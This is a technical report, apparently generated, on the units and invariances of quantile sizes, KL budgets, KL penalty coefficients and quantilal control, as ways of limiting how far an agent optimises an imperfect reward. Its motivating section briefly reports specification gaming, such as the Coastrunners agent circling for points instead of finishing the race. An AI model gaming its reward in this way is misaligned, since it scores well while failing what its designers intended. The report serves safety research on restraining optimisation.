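# Units and Invariances of Conservatism Parameters: Quantile Size, KL Budgets and Penalty Coefficients

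## Three kinds of conservatism parameter and how to test them for units

A conservatism parameter is a number that sets how far an agent may go from trusted behaviour in pursuit of reward. A quantile size confines the agent to the top share of what a trusted source might do. A KL budget caps a statistical measure of how far the agent's behaviour has moved from that source, while a KL coefficient penalizes the same movement. Impact penalties, which penalize an agent's side effects, work much like the KL coefficient. A setting that worked on one task will mean the same thing on the next only if it does not depend on the arbitrary scale chosen for the reward.

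### Why limit the optimisation of a reward

Designers restrain agents because the reward they write down usually only approximates what they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists some well-known failures. A reinforcement learner playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximised its score by circling one small spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for speed grew large legs and fell over. These are examples of specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the written reward but does badly at what the designer wanted.

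A designer who can't fix the reward may still have a source of unexciting but acceptable behaviour, such as human demonstrations or a language model before reward training. That source supplies the base distribution γ, which gives each action the probability that the source would take it. Training papers also call it the reference policy. The agent then uses the reward to improve on γ, but only within a limit.

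Carey tested the idea on three control tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but was rewarded for its displacement to the right, and the agent trained on that reward stayed on the right-hand hill. In all three tasks, agents that optimised the poor reward did badly on true performance, and agents under a quantile limit did better. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, the limited agents did clearly better on one task, at the tightest quantile size, and somewhat worse on the other two. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for using a quantile limit than for any particular quantile size.

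### Three rules on a finite set of actions

Suppose the agent has to pick one action a from a finite set. The base distribution gives each action a probability γ(a). When choosing, the agent judges each action by its score r(a), which under uncertainty is usually an expected reward. A policy π is any probability distribution over the actions, and its expected score is R(π) = Σ π(a)·r(a). None of the rules below can select an action with γ(a) = 0, so we assume that γ(a) > 0 for every action.

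Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It samples from the base distribution γ restricted to its top fraction q by score. The agent ranks the actions, starts at the best, and works down until their base probabilities add up to q. Actions above the cut-off get probability γ(a)/q, the action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and actions below it get zero. Carey's version lets the designer order tied actions arbitrarily. At q = 1 the rule reproduces γ, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes ordinary maximisation.

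The rule's safety argument depends on the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. If the actions have a hidden cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of relying on γ itself. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains that this means at most ten times the cost for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. Carey adds that the quantilizer offers the best guarantee only when the part of the designer's wishes that the reward leaves out has an upper limit.

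The other two rules use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the agent's policy from the base:

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a)·log( π(a)/γ(a) )

The KL divergence is the expected log ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base policy's, taken under the new policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The formula does not include reward, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For example, an agent that moves all its probability onto an action with base probability 1/4 has diverged by log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

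Under a KL budget ε, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected score among those with KL(π‖γ) ≤ ε. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, there is no hard limit, and the agent maximises

R(π) − β·KL(π‖γ)

so that each nat of divergence has to earn at least β in expected score to be worth having.

### Both KL rules lead to an exponential policy

The penalty rule has an exact solution. Take the candidate policy

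p(a) = γ(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ γ(a)·exp(r(a)/β)

and Z is only there to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β·log(p(a)/γ(a)) + β·log Z. Substitute this for r(a) in the agent's objective, and the γ terms cancel:

R(π) − β·KL(π‖γ) = −β·KL(π‖p) + β·log Z

The last term is the same for every π. The term before it is never positive and is zero only when π equals p, so p is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this form. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same result by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, which shows that log(π(a)/γ(a)) equals r(a)/β plus a constant.

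For the budget rule, choose β so that p diverges from γ by exactly ε nats. Now let π be any rival policy that stays within the budget. Since p is the best policy under the penalty,

R(π) ≤ R(p) − β·(ε − KL(π‖γ)) ≤ R(p)

and the rival can't beat p on expected score. The budget rule therefore yields the same family of policies, γ·exp(r/β) up to normalisation. What differs is who picks β. Under a penalty the designer types it in, and under a budget the problem itself fixes it, given ε, γ and the scores.

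A suitable β exists as long as the scores are not all equal and the budget is below log(1/g), where g is the total base probability of the top-scoring actions. As β falls from very large values towards zero, the divergence of p rises from zero towards log(1/g). With a budget of log(1/g) or more, the agent can put all its probability on the top-scoring actions, and the limit no longer binds.

Physicists know this policy as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s for problems with KL costs, and researchers fine-tuning language models later rediscovered it largely independently. As a result, the notation varies. For example, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) writes the penalty with an inverse temperature η = 1/β, so a larger η means a less cautious agent.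 In this report, β always multiplies the divergence, so a larger β means more caution.

The formula describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that practitioners often omit the explicit KL term, and that models tend to stay near the base policy anyway because training starts there and rarely runs to convergence. They also note that two actions with equal scores keep, at the optimum, the ratio of probabilities they had under γ, which is easy to check from the formula.

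### Four actions

A small example illustrates the rules, and the proofs will use it too. Four actions, A, B, C and D, each have base probability 1/4, and their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Expected score | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.50 | 0.693 |
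| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.644 | 2.49 | 0.439 |

By the argument above, a KL budget of 0.439 nats gives the same policy as the penalty with β = 1. If q is 0.3 instead of 1/2, the cut-off falls inside C, so action D has probability 0.25/0.3 = 5/6 and C has the remaining 1/6.

The quantilizer and the exponential policy earn almost the same expected score here, but they are cautious in different ways. The exponential policy diverges less from the base, measured in nats, and still picks the worst action about once in thirty tries. But it makes D about 2.6 times as likely as the base did, while the quantilizer makes it only twice as likely. If D exploits a mistake in the reward, the quantilizer is safer despite its larger divergence.

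### Rewriting the reward

Now suppose someone rewrites the scores without changing anything about the actions themselves. Four kinds of rewriting matter, and they run roughly from narrow to wide. A shift replaces r by r + b and so moves the zero point. A positive scaling replaces r by a·r, with a above zero, and so changes the unit. A positive affine transformation does both, giving a·r + b. A strictly increasing transformation replaces r by any f(r) that keeps the scores in the same order. Shifts and positive scalings are both special cases of positive affine transformations, which are in turn special cases of strictly increasing ones. (Neither shifts nor scalings contain the other.)

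Squaring is strictly increasing on the four scores above, but it isn't affine. It gives 0, 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the order but widens the gap between C and D from 1 to 5 while leaving the gap between A and B at 1. No choice of a and b would do that. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, use the same function as an example and note that it preserves order only among non-negative numbers, since −5 is less than 4 but 25 is greater than 16.

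A rule is invariant to a transformation if, with its parameter held fixed, it yields the same policy before and after, whatever the base distribution and the scores. The parameter must be held fixed because a designer who could retune it after each change of unit could often recover the old policy, and the test would then distinguish very poorly between rules. Suppes and Zinnes face a similar choice with the equation y = αx, where x and y are measurements in arbitrary units. The equation still holds after a change of units only if α may change too. Similarly, a conservatism parameter has a unit if it must be reset whenever the unit of reward changes, and is a pure number if it never needs resetting for that reason.

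A parameter that fails only under strictly increasing transformations can still be a pure number. The policy then depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, that is, on the shape of the reward.

### Why the scale of a reward is often arbitrary

Units matter here because rewards generally have no natural scale in decision theory. The standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, recovers an agent's utilities from its preferences between lotteries, but only up to a positive affine transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. But Amsterdam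 could equally be 1 and Cardiff 5, which puts Bangkok at 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, so none of this person's choices could tell us which to use.

If an agent averages over uncertain outcomes, its preferences stay the same when its reward is given a new unit and a new zero, but they can change under other transformations that preserve the order of the outcomes. For example, an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 has expectation 3, so the agent prefers it to an even chance of 0 and 5, which has expectation 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble's expectation becomes 5 and the agent now prefers it.

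Some rewards are less arbitrary than this. A reward in dollars has a natural zero, and only its scale is arbitrary, since it could also be measured in cents. A reward that counts completed tasks has both a natural zero and a natural unit. Even then, the designer has to decide how many completed tasks should offset one nat of divergence.

### Which statements about a parameter are meaningful

Measurement theory has a test for claims that involve arbitrary scales, which builds on work by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) sorted scales by the transformations that preserve their information, and observed that it is meaningless to call one value twice another on the Centigrade and Fahrenheit scales. For example, 60°C is twice 30°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

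Suppes and Zinnes turned the observation into a definition: a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of scale. Statements about ratios of temperatures fail this test, but statements about ratios of temperature differences pass, because the zero point drops out of each difference and the unit then cancels. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from the mathematician Fred Roberts, who remarked that his claim to outweigh the elephant in the zoo is meaningful because it is false in both pounds and kilograms.

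The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* records considerable debate about the wider implications of Stevens's scheme, and Stevens himself conceded that researchers who average merely ordinal data often get useful results. Suppes and Zinnes also allow that their condition may be necessary for meaningfulness without being sufficient, but testing a conservatism parameter for units requires only that it be necessary. If a statement about an agent becomes false when the reward is converted from dollars to cents, it was not about the agent alone. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of the sentence that Stendhal weighed 150 on a certain day in 1839, which has no clear meaning without a unit. The sentence "This agent runs at a coefficient of 0.1" may have the same problem.

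Stevens noted that percentiles depend only on the order of the data, while an item at the mean is sure to stay there only under linear transformations. The quantilizer cuts the base distribution at a percentile, and both KL rules maximise a mean, so his classification suggests that the quantilizer will be invariant to more transformations than the KL rules. The table lists the results for each rule with its parameter held fixed, and the next sections prove them.

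| Rule | Shift | Positive scaling | Positive affine | Strictly increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, fixed q | same policy | same policy | same policy | same policy |
| KL budget, fixed ε | same policy | same policy | same policy | policy can change |
| KL penalty, fixed β | same policy | policy can change | policy can change | policy can change |

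## Quantile size depends only on the ranking of actions

A quantilizer uses the scores only to sort the actions, so any change to the scores that preserves this order leaves the policy unchanged. The definition in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers out of models trained on human text, requires only an ordering over outputs. A utility function is one way to supply that ordering.

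### The proof

For an action a, let G(a) be the total base probability of the actions that score strictly higher, and let T(a) be the total base probability of the actions that score exactly the same, including a itself. With quantile size q, there are three cases:

- If G(a) + T(a) ≤ q, the whole group tied with a fits into the top fraction, and π(a) = γ(a)/q.
- If G(a) ≥ q, better actions have already filled the top fraction, and π(a) = 0.
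- Otherwise the cut-off falls inside the tied group, whose members have to share the remaining q − G(a). If they share it in proportion to their base probabilities, π(a) = (γ(a)/q)·(q − G(a))/T(a).

Replacing every score r(a) with f(r(a)), where f is strictly increasing, preserves the ranking of the actions, including ties. G(a) and T(a) are therefore sums over the same actions as before. The formula otherwise depends only on γ and q, which f doesn't change, so the policy is the same.

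In the four-action example with q = 1/2, G is 0 for D, 1/4 for C and 1/2 for B, so the agent chooses C or D with equal probability. Squaring the scores changes them to 0, 1, 4 and 9 but leaves G the same, so the agent's choice probabilities don't change. Its expected score rises from 2.5 to 6.5, but the rule does not use the expected score.

The transformation can differ from state to state if the agent quantilizes separately in each state, because G and T then only compare actions available in that state. A designer could multiply the scores by a thousand in one state and cube them in another without changing the agent's behaviour in either. For a language model the states are prompts, so a reward model can score all responses too high on some prompts and too low on others, as long as it ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. This no longer holds when the ranking includes more than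 one state. Carey ranked whole episodes, and a transformation that favoured episodes from one starting position could change which episodes are in the top fraction.

Carey's training procedure uses the reward only to rank the demonstrations. It keeps the top fraction q and trains a network to imitate those demonstrations, without using the reward again. The Mountain Car task had 901 demonstrations, so q = 1/4 keeps about 225 of them.

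Unlike a quantile, a cut-off written as a score depends on the scale of the scores. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) compares several decision rules, including a satisficer that picks at random among the options with expected utility of at least t. With t = 2, the satisficer also picks C or D with equal probability. But if all the scores are halved, no action reaches 2 and the satisficer has no options left. The threshold t has the same unit as the reward, while q is a share of probability and has no unit.

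Best-of-n sampling, which draws n actions from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score, also depends only on the ranking of actions, for the same reason. With n = 2, the four actions A to D have probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, whether their scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 or 0, 1, 4, 9. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats this kind of sampling as a naive way to quantilize. Best-of-n sampling isn't identical to quantilizing, since best-of-2 still picks the worst action with probability 1/16.

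### Ties and clipping

The proof requires f to be strictly increasing. Clipping, which replaces every score above some ceiling with the ceiling, never reverses the order of two actions, but it can give them equal scores. If we clip the four scores at 2, they become 0, 1, 2 and 2, so C and D are tied.

Whether this matters depends on where the cut-off falls. At q = 1/2, the tied pair exactly fills the top half, so the policy is unchanged. At q = 1/4, the agent previously always picked D, but now only half of the tied pair fits. A ceiling is harmless if the actions at or above it have total base probability of at most q. A floor is harmless if the actions above it have total base probability of at least q, because the quantilizer then never selects the actions that the floor has merged.

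When a tie does straddle the cut-off, the published definitions disagree. With q = 1/4 and the clipped scores, Carey orders ties arbitrarily, so the agent may always pick C or always pick D. Turner and Tadepalli instead divide the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, so C and D get 1/2 each. They point out that their version needs no arbitrary choice.

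Both definitions pass the invariance test, but Carey's does so only if the designer fixes the order of tied actions in advance, without looking at the scores. If a sorting routine breaks ties at random, the policy can change between runs even when the reward hasn't changed. The expected score is the same however ties are broken, because tied actions have equal scores. Their true value to the designer may differ, though, and sharing probability among them is then more cautious because it doesn't rely on a single action.

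Rounding can also create ties by accident. The logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, is strictly increasing, but in double-precision arithmetic its values at 40 and 50 both round to exactly 1. Applying it to large scores therefore has much the same effect as clipping them.

### Transforming the utilities of outcomes

So far each action has had a single score, which under uncertainty usually summarises a gamble. Turner and Tadepalli rank options by expected utility, so the quantilizer works from a list of averages, and transforming those averages can have a different effect from transforming the utilities that go into them.

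Suppose one action gives a sure 5 and another gives an even chance of 0 or 9, for an average of 4.5. Each has base probability 1/2, and q = 1/2, so the agent always takes the sure 5. Squaring the two averages gives 25 and 20.25, so the agent's choice stays the same. Squaring the outcomes instead keeps them in the same order, but the sure action now gives 25 and the gamble averages 40.5, so the agent always gambles even though q is still 1/2.

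The quantilizer is therefore invariant to any strictly increasing transformation of the scores of actions. For the utilities of outcomes, as in expected utility theory, only positive affine transformations are guaranteed to preserve the ranking of all gambles. An even chance of utilities x and y has the same expected utility as a sure (x + y)/2. A transformation that preserves this tie for every x and y must map midpoints to midpoints, and an increasing function that does so is a straight line.

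If one action is at least as likely as another to reach every level of utility, and more likely to reach some, its average utility is higher under every strictly increasing transformation. The order can flip only when each action is more likely than the other to reach some level, as with the sure 5 and the gamble that might pay 9. If every action leads to a known outcome, as when a language-model response gets one score from one grader, there is no averaging and the order can't change. But if the designer averages the marks of three graders, squaring each mark before averaging can change the ranking, while squaring the average can't.

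A similar problem arises when an episode's score is a sum of rewards over many steps. An episode with rewards of 3 and 3 totals 6 and beats one with rewards of 0 and 5. If we square each step's reward, the totals become 18 and 25, and the ranking reverses. Adding a constant to every step can also change the ranking if episodes differ in length, because a positive constant favours longer episodes. The built-in score of the car task is −1 per step, so the fastest episodes rank highest. Adding 2 to every step makes each reward +1, so the slowest episodes rank highest. When lengths vary, only multiplying the step rewards by a positive constant is sure to keep the ranking.

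### Ranking actions by a quantile of their outcomes

A designer could make the agent ordinal at the level of outcomes as well. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Manski (1986) looked for models of rational choice whose predictions stay the same under every order-preserving change of utility. One such model ranks each action by a quantile of its outcomes, such as the median, instead of the mean. The α-quantile of a gamble is the smallest value t such that the outcome is at most t with probability at least α.

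α turns each action's gamble into a single score, and q sets how far down the list of scores the agent may go. An agent that picked the action with the best α-quantile would be an ordinary maximiser, with no restraint. But a quantilizer can use α-quantiles as its scores, and it then has two parameters, both pure numbers. It can still multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, because that cap doesn't depend on how the actions are ordered.

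Manski's proof of invariance uses the fact that if m is strictly increasing, then m(u) ≤ m(t) exactly when u ≤ t. The probability of an outcome at or below t therefore equals the probability of a transformed outcome at or below m(t), so the α-quantile moves from t to m(t). The action with the higher α-quantile still has the higher one after the transformation. In the example above, the gamble on 0 or 9 has a 0.4-quantile of 0, so an agent with α = 0.4 prefers the sure 5, and after squaring it still prefers 25 to 0. With α = 0.6, the gamble's quantile is 9, so the agent prefers the gamble both before and after squaring.

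α sets the agent's attitude to risk. Manski calls one action riskier than another if it has more probability in both the lower and upper tails, on either side of some utility level. An agent with a higher α accepts the riskier action whenever an agent with a lower α does. This comparison doesn't depend on the shape of their utility functions, whereas in expected utility theory that shape determines the attitude to risk.

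Manski also studied agents that maximise the probability of exceeding a critical utility τ. Like satisficing, this rule is ordinal only if τ changes along with the utilities.

### Quantiles are essentially the only ordinal criterion

The choice of quantiles isn't just one option among many. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, proved that a single condition singles them out. Let R be a rule that assigns a real number to every random quantity X in some collection, with the following properties:

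- The collection contains all bounded random quantities on an atomless probability space, which is one rich enough to produce any distribution.
- R(X) depends only on the distribution of X.
- R(φ(X)) = φ(R(X)) for every function φ that is continuous and increasing, whenever φ(X) is still in the collection. Here "increasing" allows flat stretches.

Then R is a quantile, and every quantile that is finite throughout the collection has these properties. Fadina and colleagues distinguish left quantiles, defined above, from right quantiles, which replace "at least α" with "more than α". The two can differ when a distribution has a gap. The mean fails the third condition because the mean of a square generally isn't the square of the mean. A 2009 theorem by Chambers needed two further assumptions, including that R never falls when a distribution improves. In the newer theorem, this follows from the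 condition on φ.

The condition allows flat stretches, so it covers clipping. The median of a clipped gamble equals the original median after clipping, although clipping may make two actions tie.

Continuity can't be dropped. Suppose R commuted with every increasing function, and let X have a continuous distribution. Let φ₁ be 1 from R(X) upwards and 0 below it, and let φ₂ be the same except that it is 0 at R(X) itself. Then φ₁(X) and φ₂(X) differ only when X equals R(X), which has probability zero, so R must give them the same value. But if R commuted with both functions, it would give 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Manski states the invariance for every strictly increasing transformation, which has the same problem. If utility is uniform between 0 and 1 and the transformation adds 1 to every value from 1/2 upwards, the median should move from 1/2 to 3/2, but by Manski's definition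 it stays at 1/2. The problem is minor because it can only break ties between actions, and it can't occur with finitely many outcomes.

A second theorem by Fadina and colleagues applies more directly to an agent's choices. Suppose the agent can compare any two gambles consistently, cares only about their distributions, and for every gamble finds some sure amount equally good. If its preferences stay the same under every continuous increasing transformation of the outcomes, it ranks gambles by a constant multiple of a quantile. The constant can be zero or negative, so the theorem also allows an agent that is indifferent to everything or one that prefers lower quantiles, though neither is sensible. The theorem also assumes preferences over all bounded gambles. An agent that only ever faces a few gambles might meet the invariance condition while ranking them in some other way.

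### The price of ignoring size

A quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. Suppose an agent ranks actions by their median payoff. One action pays 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise. Another pays 5 with probability 0.6 and loses a million otherwise. Both medians are 5, so the agent is indifferent. If the second action paid 5.01 instead of 5, the agent would strictly prefer it.

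Lowering α makes the agent ignore fewer disasters, but it still ignores any with a probability below α, which is 1% when α = 0.01. Banks and insurers have met the same problem with Value-at-Risk, which is a quantile of losses. Fadina and colleagues note that recent Basel Accords, the international rules for bank capital, proposed replacing it with Expected Shortfall, which averages over the tail, though Value-at-Risk is still widely used.

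Every ordinal rule has this problem. A strictly increasing transformation can turn a loss of a million into a loss of one, or the reverse, without changing the order of outcomes, so a rule that is unaffected by all such transformations can't account for the size of the loss. Manski thought the quantile agent was indifferent between too many actions, and proposed giving it a list of quantiles, each used only to break ties left by the earlier ones. This rule is still ordinal, and if the list is rich enough, it never ranks an action equal to one with a better distribution. But it doesn't help in the 5.01 case, because the first quantile already determines the choice there.

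Quantiles also make planning harder. The mean of a two-stage gamble stays the same if each second-stage gamble is replaced by its mean, so an agent that maximizes the mean can plan backwards from the end. Manski points out that quantiles don't combine in this way. Suppose a first stage leads with probability 0.6 to a second gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.6, and all other outcomes pay 0. The second gamble has a median of 10, and if we replace it with that value, the first stage also has a median of 10. But the probability of getting 10 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the true median is 0.

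Researchers in quantile reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a quantile of its total reward, can handle this by including the reward collected so far in the state. Some of them assume only a ranking of whole episodes, without numerical rewards. If the total is a sum of numerical rewards, though, the quantile criterion protects only against transformations of the total, because transforming each step's reward can still reorder the episodes.

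Full ordinal invariance seems a poor choice for an agent that is supposed to be cautious, because it would make the agent ignore the rare and very bad outcomes that its designer usually worries about most. Ranking actions by expected utility takes the size of a disaster into account, but it requires utilities that are correct up to the choice of a unit and a zero point.

### Quantilal control swaps q for a price

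Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control extends quantilization to a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves among finitely many states. The agent's action in each state sets the probabilities of the next state, and each state gives a reward. A number η replaces q as the parameter. The agent multiplies a worst-case cost by η and subtracts the result from its reward.

It helps to start with a single decision. The reward leaves out a cost that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the base distribution. Against a policy π, the worst such cost falls entirely on the action whose probability π has raised by the largest factor. If that action is a, the cost can be as large as 1/γ(a), and its expected value under π is then π(a)/γ(a). The agent therefore maximises

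R(π) − η·max π(a)/γ(a)

where the maximum runs over all actions. Among policies that raise no probability by more than a factor of 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score. So the agent in effect chooses q for itself, and picks the one that maximises V(q) − η/q, where V(q) is the average score in the top fraction q. The table gives this quantity for the four actions with η = 0.5.

| q | Scores 0, 1, 2, 3 | Scores 0, 10, 20, 30 | Scores 0, 1, 4, 9 |
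|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 | 28.00 | 7.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | 24.00 | 5.50 |
| 3/4 | 1.33 | 19.33 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 14.50 | 3.00 |

With the original scores, the agent behaves as a quantilizer with q = 1/2. If the scores are multiplied by ten or squared, it switches to q = 1/4 and always picks D. Values of q between those in the table never do better, because the quantity being maximized is linear in 1/q between them. The policy is still a quantilizer, but its q now depends on the unit of reward. Like β, η is measured in units of reward, so keeping q the same requires η to grow tenfold when the scores do.

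One natural way to choose η is to estimate how much the reward overstates an action's true value, on average, under the base distribution. That estimate also grows tenfold when both quantities change unit, so a designer can reset η correctly by recalculating the estimate each time instead of copying η = 0.5 from one task to the next.

In the sequential version, the agent starts from a reference policy σ, and Z_π(s) is the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s. The agent maximises its average reward minus η times the largest ratio Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) across states. The follow-up essay *computing an exact quantilal policy* turns this into a linear program, which can be solved exactly in polynomial time. The state rewards and η are coefficients in the program, so a ranking of the states isn't enough to write it down. Multiplying all the rewards and η by the same positive number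 leaves the solution unchanged, but multiplying only the rewards may change it.

Going back to a fixed q, by capping the ratio at 1/q and dropping η, restores invariance to positive affine transformations of the state rewards, but not ordinal invariance. Suppose the agent can move to a safe state that pays 5, or take a risk that leads with equal chances to a state that pays 0 or one that pays 9. The reference policy does each half the time, and q = 1/2. Always playing safe doubles the share of time in the safe state, and always taking the risk doubles it in the other two, so the cap allows both. The agent plays safe, since the expected reward is 5, compared with 4.5 for the risk. Squaring the state rewards preserves their order, but the agent then takes the risk, since its expected reward is 40.5, compared with 25 for playing safe.

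If the agent could choose any distribution over these three states, it would be an ordinary quantilizer over states and split its time evenly between 9 and 5, before and after squaring. But no policy can reach the 9 without also risking the 0. The agent must therefore choose between gambles over states, and comparing gambles by their averages requires the sizes of the rewards. The agent loses its invariance to scale because of η, but it would lose its ordinal invariance even with a fixed q. Carey's treatment of sequential tasks avoids this by taking whole policies as the actions and ranking them by their return over an episode. A strictly increasing change to the policies' expected returns then makes no difference, but a change to the rewards within an episode still can.

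## KL budgets ignore reward scale but not reward shape

The KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward, so rescoring outcomes leaves the same policies within a budget of ε nats, though it can change which of them has the highest expected score.

### Why a change of unit makes no difference

Suppose the designer replaces the scores r with a·r + b, with a > 0. The expected score of every policy changes from R(π) to a·R(π) + b, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The agent therefore picks the same policy from the same set. This proof doesn't use the exponential formula, so it also covers budgets too large to bind.

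The best policy under a KL budget ε is proportional to γ·exp(r/β), where β takes whatever value makes the divergence equal ε. If r is replaced by a·r + b, with a > 0, the best policy becomes proportional to γ·exp((a·r + b)/β′) for some new value β′. The factor exp(b/β′) is the same for every action, so it cancels. Setting β′ = a·β then gives back the old policy, which already has the right divergence. If the rewards grow tenfold, so does β, and the designer doesn't have to change ε.

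β is also the rate at which the best achievable score rises as the budget grows. In the four-action example, a budget of 0.439 nats gives β = 1, so another 0.01 nats would raise the expected score by about 0.01. A price of this kind has to be in units of reward per nat, but the designer sets ε, which isn't.

An algorithm can find β by minimising a function of one variable:

g(β) = β·ε + β·log Σ γ(a)·exp(r(a)/β)

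*SPO* (Macfarlane, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this function in a reinforcement-learning algorithm that plans ahead. The function's slope at β is ε minus the divergence of the exponential policy for that β, so gradient descent raises β when the policy diverges by more than ε and lowers it when the policy diverges by less. For the four actions and a budget of 0.439 nats, the minimum is at β = 1, where the function equals 2.49, the best expected score within the budget.

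### Squaring the scores changes the policy

A strictly increasing transformation f usually changes the policy. Suppose the budget binds and the policy is the same before and after f. Then log(π/γ) equals both r/β plus a constant and f(r)/β′ plus another constant, so f(r) = (β′/β)·r plus a constant for every score that occurs. f must therefore be a positive affine transformation on those scores, and any other f changes the policy.

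The table gives the best policy for the four actions under a budget of 0.439 nats.

| Scores | β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.644 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10.0 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.644 |
| 0, 1, 4, 9 | 3.76 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.179 | 0.678 |

Squaring widens the gap between C and D the most, so the agent uses more of its KL budget to favor D and less to avoid A. It picks D, the best action, more often, but also picks A, the worst, almost twice as often. Its expected score on the original scale falls slightly, from 2.49 to 2.47.

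Reward shape doesn't matter when the reward takes only two values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A straight line passes through any two points, so every strictly increasing transformation is affine on those two values and leaves the policy unchanged. A KL budget is then as insensitive to these transformations as a quantile size, but this no longer holds once the grader gives partial credit.

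One guarantee does survive every rewriting. If an action has base probability g, then its new probability p must satisfy

p·log(p/g) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − g)) ≤ ε

because treating all the other actions as one can only reduce the divergence. With 0.439 nats, no set of scores can raise D above about 0.697. The guarantee is weak for rare actions, though. An action with a base probability of one in a million could reach about 4.5%, which is 45,000 times its base rate, while a quantilizer with q = 1/2 could at most double it.

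### One budget for many prompts

A language model answers many prompts, so its designer must choose between one budget for the average divergence across prompts and a separate budget for each prompt. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) defines the problem with an average over prompts, and SPO averages over the states of its environment. With an average budget, the same β applies to every prompt or state.

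Suppose two equally common prompts each offer the four actions with scores 0 to 3, and the average budget is 0.439 nats. The shared β is then 1, and each prompt uses 0.439 nats. If the scores on the second prompt are multiplied by 10, β rises to about 5.5. The second prompt then uses about 0.86 nats and the first only 0.02. On the first prompt, the probability of D falls from 0.64 to 0.32, close to its base probability of 0.25, even though that prompt's scores have not changed.

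Separate budgets prevent this because each prompt has its own β. Multiplying the scores on the second prompt by 10 only raises the second β from 1 to 10. Both separate and average budgets allow a different zero for each prompt, but only separate budgets allow a different unit for each.

Designers often train reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt. These comparisons show only differences in score, so each prompt's zero is a convention. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) fixes the zero by adding a small penalty that keeps the scores centred on it. The best policy under either kind of KL budget doesn't depend on the choice of zero.

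However, separate budgets can waste nats on prompts where all the responses are about equally good and their scores differ only by noise. An agent with a separate budget for each prompt still uses all of it there, because doing so raises the score slightly and the nats can't be used on other prompts. With an average budget, the agent would use almost none on those prompts and more on prompts where they increase reward further. An average budget is the better choice if a point of reward means the same thing on every prompt, but separate budgets are safer if it doesn't.

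### What a number of nats depends on

A budget in nats has no unit of reward, but the same number can still allow very different amounts of change.

It depends on the base distribution, to start with. An agent that always picks D diverges by 1.39 nats from the uniform base, but by only 0.11 nats from a base that already picks D nine times in ten. (Comparing budgets across base models therefore needs some care.)

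The base can also change during training. In SPO, it is the agent's current policy, so the budget limits each update but not the total distance from the starting policy. When the updates push in the same direction, that distance in KL grows faster than the number of updates. If the scores stay fixed and are normally distributed under the starting policy, k updates of ε nats each take the agent k²·ε nats away from it, so ten updates of 0.2 nats take it 20 nats away.

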